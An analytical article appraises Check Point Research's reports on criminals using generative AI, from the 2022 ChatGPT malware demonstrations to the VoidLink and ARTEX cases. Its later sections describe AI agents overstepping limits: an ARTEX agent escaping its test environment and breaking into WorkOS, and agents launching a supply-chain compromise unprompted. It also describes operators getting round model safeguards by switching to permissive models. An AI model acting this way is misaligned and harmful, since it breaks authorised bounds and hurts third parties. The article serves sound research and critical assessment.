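# Check Point Research and its reports on criminal use of generative AI

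## What Check Point Research is and how it produces its reports

Check Point Research (CPR) is the threat intelligence arm of Check Point Software Technologies, an Israeli company that sells security products. CPR collects and analyses evidence about attackers, their tools and their plans. It began publishing on generative AI and crime in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its report of 6 January 2023 that criminals had begun to use the chatbot received wide press coverage.

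Some terms recur throughout this work. Malware is software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer. An infostealer is malware that collects files or passwords and sends them to an attacker. ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI system that produces text and code from written requests. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so it can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Honest testers and criminals often use the same software, which makes some of CPR's evidence harder to interpret.

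### The company and its researchers

Gil Shwed, Marius Nacht and Shlomo Kramer founded Check Point in 1993. Their first product was a firewall, which filters network traffic. In 2025 the company had revenue of about $2.7 billion and about 6,800 employees, and it says it protects more than 100,000 organisations. According to Check Point's *Leadership* page, Nadav Zafrir became chief executive in December 2024 and had previously commanded Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit.

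The Check Point Research website opened on 17 August 2017. The launch announcement described it as a platform for informing other threat intelligence specialists (Check Point, 2017). The team is older than the site, whose archive includes posts from May 2017 on the outbreak of WannaCry, a piece of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Check Point's incident response team began tracking WannaCry on 12 May. Two days later the company was telling victims not to pay, and by 15 May its researchers had registered a web domain that worked as a kill switch. That month, Check Point Research also reported catching Necurs, a large network of hijacked computers, distributing another ransomware called Jaff.

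Dark Reading's *Inside the Check Point Research Team's Investigation Process*, reported from a company conference in New Orleans around early 2020, is the fullest outside account of how the group works. CPR then had 150 to 200 people working on malware and software flaws, some discovering new threats and the rest investigating them. Oded Vanunu, who ran research into product vulnerabilities, said researchers gathered millions of log entries an hour from the company's sensors, while analysts looked for anomalies that might indicate an attack. Such anomalies, he said, had led the team to flaws in TikTok, Fortnite and Zoom. Other investigations began with one person's curiosity. A researcher interested in linguistics noticed typing errors in a Facebook post, matched them to similar errors elsewhere, and found a Libyan criminal who was spreading malware through the site.

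The team has since grown a little, to over 200 analysts and researchers, according to CPR's description of itself on Filigran's *CheckPoint Blog* (2026) page. CPR says they use open material, intelligence from the dark web (sites that require anonymising software) and ThreatCloud, Check Point's own network for collecting attack data.

Maya Horowitz and Lotem Finkelstein have publicly led most of this work. Horowitz was threat intelligence group manager when the site opened, and wrote the introduction to Check Point's *Security Report 2023* (2023) as vice president for research. Finkelstein is a former major in Israeli military intelligence who took over the company's threat intelligence department in 2018, according to the speaker biography in InfoconDB's *Lotem Finkelstein*. Finkelstein was director of CPR by May 2025, when Check Point (2025) announced its first AI Security Report, and vice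 president by July 2026.

### Four kinds of evidence

CPR's AI reports combine laboratory demonstrations, forum posts, material recovered from attackers and data from customers. These kinds of evidence support very different claims, and a report can switch from one kind to another within a page.

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers try something themselves, which can show that it is possible but not that any criminal has done it. CPR's first ChatGPT report, published in December 2022, was a demonstration of this kind. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes another, in which researchers built a fake "personal doctor" assistant inside ChatGPT and used it to send patients' details to an outside server without the usual warning to the user. They reported the flaw to OpenAI, which fixed it on 20 February 2026, and they found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

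An underground forum is an online board where people who are, or present themselves as, criminals trade tools, stolen data and advice. A post there shows what someone claims to have done, but it cannot show that the tool worked or that the poster ever used it. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and beginners to boast. Check Point Research sometimes makes clear that it is reporting a claim. Its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes the output as "alleged" in the caption to a forum member's screenshot of AI-written malware.

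CPR raises the opposite problem in the same digest. Most of the observable evidence of criminals' use of AI is forum activity, and most of that activity comes from people with fairly crude methods. More capable criminals leave far fewer traces, so a researcher who relies on forums may miss them and overrate the people who post.

Recovered malware and attackers' files are firmer evidence. They show what someone built or attempted, and other analysts can examine the same material if CPR shares it. They do not alone show that an attack succeeded, and a finished program may not reveal how its author wrote it. CPR first thought a team had made VoidLink, a malware framework (a set of malicious components built to work together and be extended), but exposed planning files later pointed to one developer with an AI agent. A tool also does not always reveal its owner's purpose. RAPTOR, a set of instructions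 that turns a coding agent into a security tester, is legitimate open-source software by established researchers, and CPR has seen forum members sharing it.

Recovered material is also an unrepresentative sample. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) states that every operation it covers came to light through the attacker's mistakes or through monitoring by an AI company. Careful attackers who avoid the monitored services are therefore likely to be missing from the record, and nobody knows how many there are.

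Telemetry is data that a security company collects from its customers' systems through its own products. Check Point's telemetry can show what its products detected among its customers and how the count changed over time. Those customers are not a random sample of organisations, so the figures can't be generalised to all organisations. Check Point Research's *Global Cyber Attacks Rise in January 2026 as Ransomware Activity Increases* (2026) gives an average of 2,090 attacks a week for "organisations worldwide", but the count can only include networks the company can observe. The figure also depends on what the software classes as an attack, so a new detection rule or a new group of customers could change it even if criminals did nothing differently. Much of the telemetry in the AI reports measures how often employees type sensitive information into AI tools, rather than criminal activity.

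Some of the evidence in Check Point Research's reports was gathered by others. The web page for its digests, the *AI Threat Landscape Digest Resource Hub*, lists recovered attacker materials, forensic analysis and forum observation as primary sources, and then adds "major research of the last months", a good part of which is other people's. CPR's wording can blur the difference between its own findings and theirs. In the introduction to the 2026 annual report, Finkelstein writes, "We watched criminal groups breach government agencies at scale". The main such case in CPR's 2026 publications is a breach of nine Mexican agencies. The March-April digest credits it to "researchers" who recovered files from the attacker's servers, and the company's press release attributes the details to industry reports. The underlying evidence may well be good, but CPR is relaying it, so its account does not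 count as a second confirmation.

### From technical report to press release

CPR publishes its findings at several lengths and for several audiences. The technical reports on its research site are the most detailed. Those listed for autumn 2026 include an analysis of a new infostealer called Aokigahara, a security assessment of LiteLLM (open-source software that passes requests to language models) and a report on a Chinese-speaking attacker who had turned to targets in Brazil. Reports like these are the easiest to check because they describe particular programs and flaws. The site also carries a weekly bulletin of security news, which had a heading for AI threats by February 2026.

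The company blog runs shorter versions for customers and general readers. *The Agentic Era Arrives*, for example, condenses the January-February digest and links to the full text. Check Point also sends press releases to journalists, and trade sites often reprint them nearly word for word.

Two series deal only with AI. Check Point launched the annual AI Security Report on 30 April 2025 at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event in San Francisco (Check Point, 2025). The second edition came out in July 2026, with four chapters on AI as a weapon, AI as a target, forged identities and leaks of company data. The AI Threat Landscape Digest began on 29 March 2026 and is meant to appear every two months. The second issue followed on 26 May, and Check Point Research posted another on 17 September. Both series are separate from the general annual survey, most recently Check Point Research's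 *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026), which covers AI as one subject among several.

Check Point's shorter publications can state a claim more strongly than its longer ones. In the January-February digest, CPR's researchers wrote that deep security knowledge combined with a disciplined way of using AI set the strongest case apart. In the 2026 annual report, Finkelstein wrote that the barrier of expertise between capable attackers and the rest "has been compressing steadily", and the report also quotes a ransomware group's administrator warning its members that "you still need to understand what you are doing." Check Point's press release, *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), states that this barrier "is disappearing". The direction is the same in all three, but a journalist who read only the release would come away with a stronger claim than the researchers made.

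### What Check Point sells

Check Point sells protection against the threats that CPR describes. Check Point (2026) reported revenue of $745 million for the last quarter of 2025, including $325 million from security subscriptions. AI security is now a separate product line with its own general manager. In September 2025, Check Point (2025) announced an agreement to buy Lakera, whose software protects AI applications and agents, and in 2026 it added Cyata, which controls the identities of AI agents.

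Check Point's reports also promote its products. The press release for the 2026 report gives defenders three pieces of advice, "mirroring Check Point's approach to securing the age of AI", and under each one it describes what Check Point's technology does, naming a product in two of the three cases. The full report devotes a chapter to the company's products. In the next chapter, Fred Streefland, a Check Point security executive, tells corporate security chiefs that they can succeed with the report's insights and "the suggested Check Point products". The research and the products are most closely linked in the chapter on data leaks, where Check Point supplies the figures on risky prompts and also sells a product that screens prompts. Salespeople also use the wider theme of AI threats. ITWeb's *Check Point Software announces autonomous security platform to counter agentic AI-driven attacks*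 (2026) reported that when the company launched an automated testing product in June 2026, its country manager for southern Africa opened the pitch with the power of new AI models to find exploitable flaws.

None of this is hidden, and it predates generative AI. In the 2017 release that launched the research site, Horowitz urged organisations to buy prevention, Check Point's speciality, instead of relying on detection. Vanunu told Dark Reading that "you can't sell products to defense infrastructures" without knowing how hackers work. That fairly describes why a security company pays for research, and it gives CPR a reason to be accurate, because a product built on a mistaken account of an attack will not stop it.

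CPR's commercial interest is not evidence that a given finding is false. CPR also publishes findings that do little to help sales. In its 2026 report, it describes chatbots built specifically for crime as technically weak and in decline, and says criminals who run their own models mostly get poor results.

The more likely distortion comes from the choice of what to publish. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay's *A tale of two cybers* (2020) examined a dataset of public threat reporting by security companies and independent research centres, along with three case studies. It argues that commercial firms look at only some threats and report publicly on only some of those. They prioritise sophisticated attacks on prominent victims and tend to leave out attacks on civil society groups, which cannot afford expensive protection. The paper is about political targeting, not AI, but a similar selection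 applies to reports on AI, because an analyst who finds AI in an attack usually has much more to publish than one who finds an ordinary attack without it. Even if every report is accurate, the series as a whole could make AI look more common in crime than it is.

CPR's findings gain weight when outsiders confirm them. Another laboratory may analyse the same sample, the maker of a flawed product may confirm and fix the flaw, or an AI company may find matching activity in its own logs. CPR has itself noted a case where such checks were missing. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that had used its coding agent. CPR's March-April digest records that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker.

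Rival security companies offer a weaker check because they sell similar products and share the incentive, though they see different customers. Sophos (2026), drawing on more than 625,000 client organisations, concluded that AI lets attackers carry out familiar operations faster and that evidence of entirely new types of attack remains limited. CPR's researchers similarly wrote in the March-April digest that the techniques are old but their speed and scale have changed. Reporting a new kind of attack would have helped both companies sell their products, so their agreement that the techniques are mostly familiar is some evidence that they are right.

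## The ChatGPT reports of December 2022 and January 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and security researchers soon began testing whether it would write malicious code. Computer security researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt did so within days, according to CyberScoop's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware*. CPR published a more ambitious test on 19 December.

### The December demonstration

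In *OpwnAI*, Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022) set out to have OpenAI's models produce every part of an attack. They used ChatGPT and Codex, a system that turned plain English into code. Their rule was that the models would write all the code and the researchers would only assemble and run it.

ChatGPT wrote a phishing email that posed as a notice from a web hosting company. OpenAI's interface warned that the content might break its rules but supplied it anyway. After several rounds of requests, ChatGPT also wrote a small program that would sit inside an Excel file and download other software. Codex wrote that software, a reverse shell, which lets an attacker control someone else's computer remotely. The researchers then made a second program that took instructions in English, got matching code from Codex and ran it on the infected machine.

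The experiment showed that two publicly available models would supply all the components of a simple attack despite OpenAI's safeguards, but not that a beginner could use them this way. Ben-Moshe and colleagues chose the attack, knew what each part had to do, saw that the first version of the Excel code was naive and asked for a better one. They did not give the task to a novice or compare the results with ready-made tools already available online. They also wrote that "simple procedures" would defend against the attack. They deliberately kept each technique basic to avoid publishing too much malicious code, so the experiment also did not measure the most that the models could do.

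In their introduction, the researchers wrote that easier code generation "can help less-skilled threat actors effortlessly launch cyber-attacks", although no such actors had taken part in the research.

### The three forum cases

Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), published on 6 January, examined whether criminals were doing any of this themselves. CPR searched several large underground forums and presented three cases.

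On 29 December a forum user had started a thread about using ChatGPT to recreate malware from published research. The user shared an infostealer that looked for 12 common types of file, such as Office documents, PDFs and images, and sent copies to a server. CPR examined the code and found that it worked as described, though crudely. It sent the files unencrypted, so outsiders might get them too. The same user posted a short program that secretly downloaded and ran a legitimate remote-login tool, and that someone could adapt to run malware instead. CPR wrote that its analysis of the infostealer "confirms the cybercriminal's claims". The analysis could confirm what the code did, but CPR's evidence that ChatGPT helped write it was the user's own account and screenshots.

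In the second case, someone using the name USDoD posted a script for encrypting files on 21 December and described it as a first attempt at programming. When another member said it looked like OpenAI's work, USDoD replied that the chatbot had given a "nice [helping] hand to finish the script". CPR called the code a "hodgepodge" of functions for signing, encrypting and decrypting files. It wrote that the script could be used legitimately, but could also become ransomware if someone fixed its errors. According to CPR, USDoD had limited technical skills but was a well-regarded member of the criminal community who sold stolen databases and access to companies' systems. USDoD had recently shared what was allegedly the member database of InfraGard, an FBI partnership with private companies.

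On New Year's Eve a third user opened a thread about using ChatGPT to create marketplaces for illegal goods. The code in the post fetched current prices for three cryptocurrencies, which such a site could use to take payments. This is a small component of a marketplace, and a lawful website that displayed exchange rates would need it too.

CPR also mentioned several threads from early January about making money with AI. Most proposed selling computer-generated art on sites such as Etsy, and one explained how to produce and sell short e-books. CPR described these as fraudulent schemes, although selling AI-generated art or books is not in itself fraud.

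Check Point Research concluded from these posts that "many cybercriminals using OpenAI have no development skills at all", and considered some of its cases clear proof. Three posts are too few to establish "many", and not all of them support the claim. CPR itself described the infostealer's author as "tech-oriented", with a record of sharing scripts and a password-phishing program, and thought this user's posts were meant to teach less capable criminals. USDoD best fits CPR's claim, but had credited the chatbot only with helping to finish a script. CPR did not assess the third user's skills. It also did not document any victims, or any attacks that used these programs.

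Elsewhere in the report CPR was more careful. It called the tools "pretty basic" and said it was "still too early to decide" whether ChatGPT would become a favourite among criminals. It also predicted, without giving a date, that it was "only a matter of time until more sophisticated threat actors" improved their use of AI. Sergey Shykevich, CPR's threat intelligence group manager, made a more testable prediction to SC Media, a trade publication. He said that more sophisticated tools and live campaigns using ChatGPT would start to appear in the next two to three months.

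### How the press reported it

Forbes' *Armed With ChatGPT, Cybercriminals Build Malware And Plot Fake Girl Bots* (2023) was fairly careful with the findings. It kept the phrase "pretty basic" and made clear that the price-fetching code was for a "theoretical payment system". It also sought an outside opinion from Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, who doubted that ChatGPT could yet write anything as complex as the major ransomware strains but expected it to help novices build simpler malware. The "fake girl bots" in the title refer to an observation by another security specialist, Alex Holden, who had seen dating scammers planning to automate their small talk. Forbes overstated one detail, reporting that the first user's second program "installed a backdoor", when CPR had said that it covertly launched a legitimate tool.

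Dark Reading's *Attackers Are Already Exploiting ChatGPT to Write Malicious Code*, of 9 January, went further. According to its subheading, the chatbot allowed people "with absolutely no coding experience to develop malware". The article said the third forum user had created "an entirely automated Dark Web marketplace", although the next paragraph quoted CPR's description of the code that fetched prices. It left out the errors in USDoD's script and CPR's remarks that the tools were basic and that it was too early to judge. HKCERT (2023), Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, passed the story on with the same headline and subheading.

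Shykevich, like the press, exaggerated what the three cases had shown. He told Dark Reading that a would-be malware author needed only to know what the program should do, and ChatGPT would write the code.

Other outlets made smaller changes to CPR's account. SC Media described the forums as "awash in real-world examples", where CPR had reported "first instances", and called USDoD's script functional despite the errors CPR had noted. It did say that the tools were basic and that the infostealer's author already had technical skill. The headline of Maruccia's *ChatGPT is also getting used to write fairly complex malicious code* contradicted CPR's assessment. Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* (2023) referred in its text to "low-level" tools and warned that it was too soon to say how much criminals would rely on the chatbot, but described the faults in USDoD's script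 as "minor", a word CPR had not used. ITBusiness.ca's *Cybercrooks starting to use ChatGPT, say researchers* kept CPR's caution about judging too early, and also repeated the claim about "many" unskilled criminals without questioning it.

Several of the articles therefore included the caveats, though their headlines seldom did. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, lists the Forbes story as one of 25 reports under the incident "ChatGPT Abused to Develop Malicious Softwares".

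The security writer Bruce Schneier responded on 10 January in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (Schneier, 2023). He judged that the code "isn't that good, but it's a start", and expected the technology to improve. He thought the technology mattered because it gave new capabilities to "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who depend on other people's tools. But he also wrote that ChatGPT-written malware was "in the wild". Security specialists normally use that phrase for malware that is circulating or attacking real targets, whereas CPR had found code in forum posts.

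### Sceptics and follow-ups in early 2023

Some of Schneier's readers were unconvinced. One, posting as Stéphane Bortzmeyer, called the report "quite far-fetched" and thought it looked like an attempt to get publicity from the interest in ChatGPT. Bortzmeyer had found the chatbot useful for dull programming tasks but said it made serious mistakes that only an expert would notice.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins made the same objection that February in MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023). Hutchins had asked ChatGPT for a program to steal cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites, from the Chrome browser. The program looked in the wrong place, expected the wrong file format, could not decrypt the data and could not send it anywhere. Hutchins could spot these faults only because of long experience with programming and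 malware. Someone without it would be stuck, and would do better to copy one of the many working examples online or pay a criminal developer.

Hutchins also objected to using forum posts as evidence, though without naming CPR. Hutchins argued that security companies had spent months promoting ChatGPT as a hacking tool, so criminals were talking about it, and that citing their talk as proof was "circular reporting". The posts Hutchins had seen came from people selling access to ChatGPT, programmers showing off and novices asking why their code did not work. The infostealer's author fits the description of a programmer showing off fairly well. USDoD fits it less well, having mentioned the chatbot only after another member raised it. Hutchins's low opinion of ChatGPT's programming applied to the version of early 2023, and later models program much better, but the objection to forum posts as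 evidence applies regardless of the model.

The threat intelligence company Recorded Future also found such posts. Its report *I, Chatbot*, published in late January 2023, described many forum users sharing "buggy but functional malware" within days of ChatGPT's launch. Recorded Future also considered low-skilled criminals a more immediate danger than governments. The report supports CPR's observation that criminals were experimenting, but it does not show how many of them found the results useful.

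CPR's follow-up in February 2023 covered ways around OpenAI's restrictions. PC Gamer's *Oops, ChatGPT can be hacked to offer illicit AI-generated content including malware* reported that sellers on the messaging app Telegram offered access to OpenAI's technology without ChatGPT's usual limits for as little as $5.50 per 100 queries. These offers show that sellers expected demand, but not what buyers achieved.

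### What wider studies of the forums found

CPR did not state how many threads it had searched or how common posts like these were. Other researchers began to provide this kind of information later in 2023. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* reported that there was a lot of chatter about ChatGPT and that malware developers used it mainly to produce snippets of code faster.

In November 2023, Sophos's research team, X-Ops, published *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a study of two Russian-language forums, Exploit and XSS, and two English-language ones, Breach Forums and Hackforums. It found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of the four, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. The researchers saw only a few examples of AI-generated malware or attack tools, all proofs of concept. Beginners were keen to make malware with ChatGPT, much as CPR had reported, but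 often could not get past its restrictions or understand the errors in the code it gave them. Members of the more professional forums mostly discussed what AI might do in future. Sophos cautioned that its sample did not represent all criminals and that livelier discussions might be happening elsewhere.

The researchers also looked at chatbots that sellers advertised specifically for crime. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in June 2023 and closed that August, when one of its developers conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Users on two forums alleged that it was a scam.

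The team found little change when it returned to the subject in January 2025. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year on one prominent Russian-language forum, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. A few criminals had added AI to their tools for spam, bulk email and searching through data. One user announced the world's first autonomous AI system for controlling infected computers, then admitted that it was "a product of my imagination". The researchers found no evidence that anyone was using AI to develop new malware or exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

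Academic researchers, who have no security products to sell, have found much the same. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of language models without safety restrictions, collected 16,106 listings from Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums by searching for the names of such models. Filtering and manual checks left 32 that were actually about these models. About 20 of them promoted applications such as WormGPT. In the rest, skilled users explained how to run an unrestricted model on one's own computer. The drop from 16,106 listings to 32 shows how much irrelevant material a keyword search can return, but it does not measure how often criminals use AI.

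The largest study is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts, selected 97,895 threads with AI-related keywords, all begun between November 2022 and December 2025, and used software to sort them by topic. They then read 3,203 threads closely: 300 drawn at random across forums and dates, 300 across topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as likely to concern "vibe coding". Vibe coding means having AI write software from instructions in ordinary language.

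About a fifth of the threads the model selected were irrelevant, and Hughes and colleagues found that using the selection alone would have given a "wholly misleading characterisation" of the forums. It was full of people discussing AI coding because they had asked the model to find such discussions. The random and topic samples showed that other uses were far more common. CPR's January 2023 report is open to the same objection, since it presented posts chosen for showing criminals using ChatGPT.

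The study comes close to directly contradicting CPR's main claim, that AI was letting people with no skills make malware. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation. Most of the people who benefited could already program, and many of their success stories were about day jobs or lawful hobbies. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve a malicious program. They also concluded that the safeguards on mainstream models were making misuse harder for beginners.

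Hughes and colleagues found that AI made more difference in spam websites, social media bots, romance scams and other schemes that earn very little per attempt and depend on volume. Generating and selling e-books was a common business model. CPR had described the same idea in January 2023, in two sentences after the malware cases, and it was closer to the later pattern than the infostealer was.

Forum studies can also miss some criminal use of AI. The Cambridge archive covers the ordinary criminal underground, and the researchers did not set out to study governments or serious organised crime. They acknowledge that people who use AI successfully may keep quiet about it, but argue that real gains would normally have produced guides, boasts and a market in AI services for crime, and they found little sign of these. This inference is reasonable for beginners, who learn from one another in public,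 but weaker for professionals. Flashpoint (2026), a threat intelligence company, argues that criminals now run adapted models on their own machines and no longer need to discuss or buy access on public forums. If so, a fall in forum discussion could mean that criminals are using AI more.

Forum discussion of AI has grown. Hughes and colleagues extended their collection to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. From January 2026, forum members began using Anthropic's Claude widely for programming, as legitimate developers were doing. They used it overwhelmingly for generic software work, and newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Sophos' *AI in the underground* (June 2026) also described AI as a prominent topic and noted more advertisements seeking people who could use it, though Sophos' researchers had not validated many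 of the sellers' claims. Palmer (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* that some malware writers now feared AI would take their customers.

In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, Ben Collier and other academics summed up their advice to industry as "don't panic yet". They were more worried about companies installing poorly secured AI systems that criminals could attack with little skill. *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, similarly judged that AI was "not (yet) fundamentally reinventing cybercrime".

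CPR's prediction about more sophisticated attackers has held up better than its claim about beginners, although the 2023 and 2025 forum studies showed no sign of the rapid change that Shykevich expected. Stronger evidence came about three years later, from outside the forums. CPR traced the VoidLink malware framework to one developer using an AI agent. Sophos investigated an attacker who stole data, deployed ransomware, and used AI agents to refine ways of evading security software, work that would have taken a human developer weeks. International Business Times UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (October 2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used autonomous AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites.

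## Later reports based on malware and attackers' own files

Several of CPR's later reports rely less on forum posts and more on malware samples and files that attackers left exposed on their servers. Such files can contain the instructions someone gave an AI system and the code it produced.

### FunkSec and Hexstrike-AI

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) cites the ransomware group FunkSec as its example of inexperienced criminals producing malware with AI. CPR wrote that solid evidence of AI-generated malware had until then come mainly from such people, or from programs that largely copied existing open-source tools. FunkSec therefore fits CPR's January 2023 description of AI helping people with modest skills. A ransomware group also has to get into its victims' systems and persuade them to pay, so FunkSec's use of AI to produce malware does not show that AI made the group successful.

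Hexstrike-AI is a security testing tool that connects language models to more than 150 other security programs and lets AI agents run them. In *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (Press Portal, 2025), Check Point called it "a fundamental shift" in how attackers could operate. Amit Weigman, Check Point's director of solution engineering, said attackers were already using the tool against newly discovered flaws, including some in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that many companies use for remote access.

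The evidence for this was forum talk. Weigman published screenshots of dark web posts in which alleged attackers discussed Hexstrike-AI, according to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*. The posts are a sign of interest in the tool, but tying it to a particular Citrix break-in would take logs or other traces from an attacked system. In November 2026, Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* included Hexstrike-AI in an overview of AI testing tools and reported that attackers were increasingly using such tools. Its remarks on Hexstrike-AI itself cover only the software the tool works with.

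### VoidLink

In December 2025 CPR found a small group of unfamiliar malware samples for Linux, an operating system that many cloud servers use. Its report *Unveiling VoidLink*, published on 13 January 2026, described them as parts of VoidLink, a framework "far more advanced than typical Linux malware". VoidLink could recognise five cloud providers, collect passwords and access keys, and adjust its behaviour to the security products it found. Its operator could add functions from a set of 37 plug-ins.

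The VoidLink framework was still under development. Many samples contained debugging information that developers normally remove, one plug-in did nothing, and another could not have worked as built. Check Point Research had seen no infections and did not know whether VoidLink was meant for criminals, for a single customer or for sale as a legitimate testing tool.

CPR attributed the framework to "Chinese-affiliated developers" who were proficient in several programming languages and had deep knowledge of operating systems. It took the thorough documentation as a sign that they had a commercial purpose. A week later, CPR explained the documentation differently, saying an AI model had written it.

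CPR based its new explanation on a server directory that the developer had left open by mistake. It contained source code, plans and files from TRAE, a programming environment with a built-in AI assistant. The plans, in Chinese, divided the work among three teams and set detailed coding rules. The earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025, covered 20 weeks, and the full set covered more than 30. But a test report dated 4 December already showed a working program of more than 88,000 lines. CPR concluded that an AI model had generated the plans, including the team structure, and that one person had probably directed an AI agent to write almost all of VoidLink.

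The TRAE files are the best evidence of AI use. The program creates them automatically, and they preserved parts of the developer's instructions, so CPR did not have to guess from the style of the code. The developer had asked the model to read a document on the framework's architecture, break the design into components and produce a plan. CPR thought some passages about legality may have been meant to get round the model's safeguards. But CPR did not have the full conversation, and the instructions it recovered concern planning. In them, the developer told the model not to write any code at that stage.

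CPR had to infer who or what wrote the code. It matched the written rules so closely that CPR saw "little room for doubt" that it had been written to follow them, but a disciplined human programmer could have followed them too. The pace of 88,000 lines in a week, or more than 12,000 a day, is harder to attribute to a person. An AI agent could produce that much, but a developer who already had a lot of code could also reach the total quickly.

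The VoidLink instructions referred to an existing repository. CPR inferred that it held a "minimal" codebase, which the AI then rewrote from end to end. CPR did not report the size of this codebase or compare it with the later version, so readers cannot tell how many of the 88,000 lines were new.

The dates are also open to doubt. CPR's research began with a compiled copy of VoidLink that someone had uploaded by 4 December to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. CPR watched VoidLink grow quickly from then on, but its account of the first week depends on timestamps in the developer's files. A working sample or an infected machine from before late November would suggest that the week of coding was a rewrite rather than a first build.

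CPR also tried to repeat the process by giving the leaked specifications to a model inside TRAE and having it build the framework in stages. The resulting code resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. CPR's screenshots go only as far as the second stage, and it did not report how long the work took or whether it produced a complete, working framework. CPR titled this part "Generating VoidLink from Scratch", although it used the design in the developer's documents instead of creating its own.

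The experiment makes CPR's account more believable because it showed that an available model could turn those specifications into similar code. It could not establish that a model wrote the original, and it did not test whether a less knowledgeable person could have produced the specifications. That second question matters most for CPR's older claim about beginners.

The case for a single developer is weaker than the case for AI. Because a model invented the three teams in the plans, the plans don't indicate how many people took part, and CPR gave no separate evidence that ruled out two or three. In January CPR wrote that one person was "likely" responsible, but in its March digest it made the claim without "likely". The January report was itself inconsistent. CPR wrote in the title that the era of advanced AI-generated malware "has begun", but in the conclusion that it "has likely begun".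 In July, CPR listed "deployment-ready" malware built by AI among the main findings of its annual report.

CPR continued to describe the developer as capable. This is plausible, because someone supplied the initial architecture, and in CPR's experiment a human still handled testing, integration and corrections. But in its first report, CPR had inferred the developer's expertise largely from the quality of the finished program, which is much weaker evidence of what the developer knew if AI wrote most of it.

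CPR's first report on VoidLink described dozens of its components and did not mention AI. In the second, CPR asked how many other frameworks had been built with AI but left no trace of it.

Other analysts could check the malware itself, because CPR published digital fingerprints of the samples that researchers can use to find the same files. CPR also credited an outside researcher known as huairenWRLD, who had investigated VoidLink after the first report.

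### ARTEX

Unlike VoidLink, which was malware written by AI, ARTEX is a tool whose AI agents carry out attacks. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for authorised penetration testing. According to Cisco Talos, the operator enters a target and an objective, a planning agent divides the objective into tasks, and other agents carry them out with ordinary security programs. The agents record their progress and discoveries in a shared map. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator connects one from an outside provider.

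On 5 November, Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reported 2,557 systems that were hosting ARTEX or had previously hosted it. Of these, 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. Ten had been set up so badly that anyone could read their entire databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' messages.

*How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) closely follows Check Point's own text. In many cases the operators set a goal, then did little beyond checking progress or occasionally changing priorities. One campaign aimed at cryptocurrency had 292 objectives, and the operator gave no further instructions after setting the goals. The agents exchanged or recorded 400,791 messages and logged 230 findings.

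The campaign earned $0. The agents had found serious vulnerabilities, but they sometimes took a successful reply from a website's programming interface as proof that they had stolen money, so some of their 230 findings may also be wrong. The message total averages nearly 1,400 per objective, but much of that activity may have been planning or repeated failure.

Other agents did more damage, breaking into systems, getting into exposed databases and obtaining cloud credentials. In one case, without an operator suggesting it, they found and carried out a supply chain compromise, an attack that reaches victims through one of their suppliers. The targets included cryptocurrency services, gambling sites, payment companies and unofficial services for signing iPhone apps. Some operators wanted code-signing certificates, which make software appear to come from a trusted developer. *36 миллиардов токенов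 и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the findings, gives the return in its title as three useful certificates for 36 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

Chinese models were the most common choice on the ten systems, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Operators had configured American models on three of them. CPR saw safeguards interrupt the work only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5. That operator soon resumed the work with more permissive Chinese models.

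### What the host counts and databases can show

CPR's figure of 2,557 counts exposed systems, some of which had stopped hosting ARTEX. It doesn't show how many criminals use the tool, because one person can run it on several servers and several people can share one. Silas Cutler, a researcher at the internet-scanning company Censys, said many operators of the exposed systems also have permission for what they do (Сизов, 2026, *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті*).

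One incident fits neither category neatly. A researcher was using ARTEX to run security benchmarks when the agent got out of its isolated test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a platform for software developers. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, reported that WorkOS confirmed the intrusion was unintended and later began using ARTEX to test its own systems. An internet scan could have counted the researcher's and WorkOS's copies, if they were exposed, alongside those of thieves.

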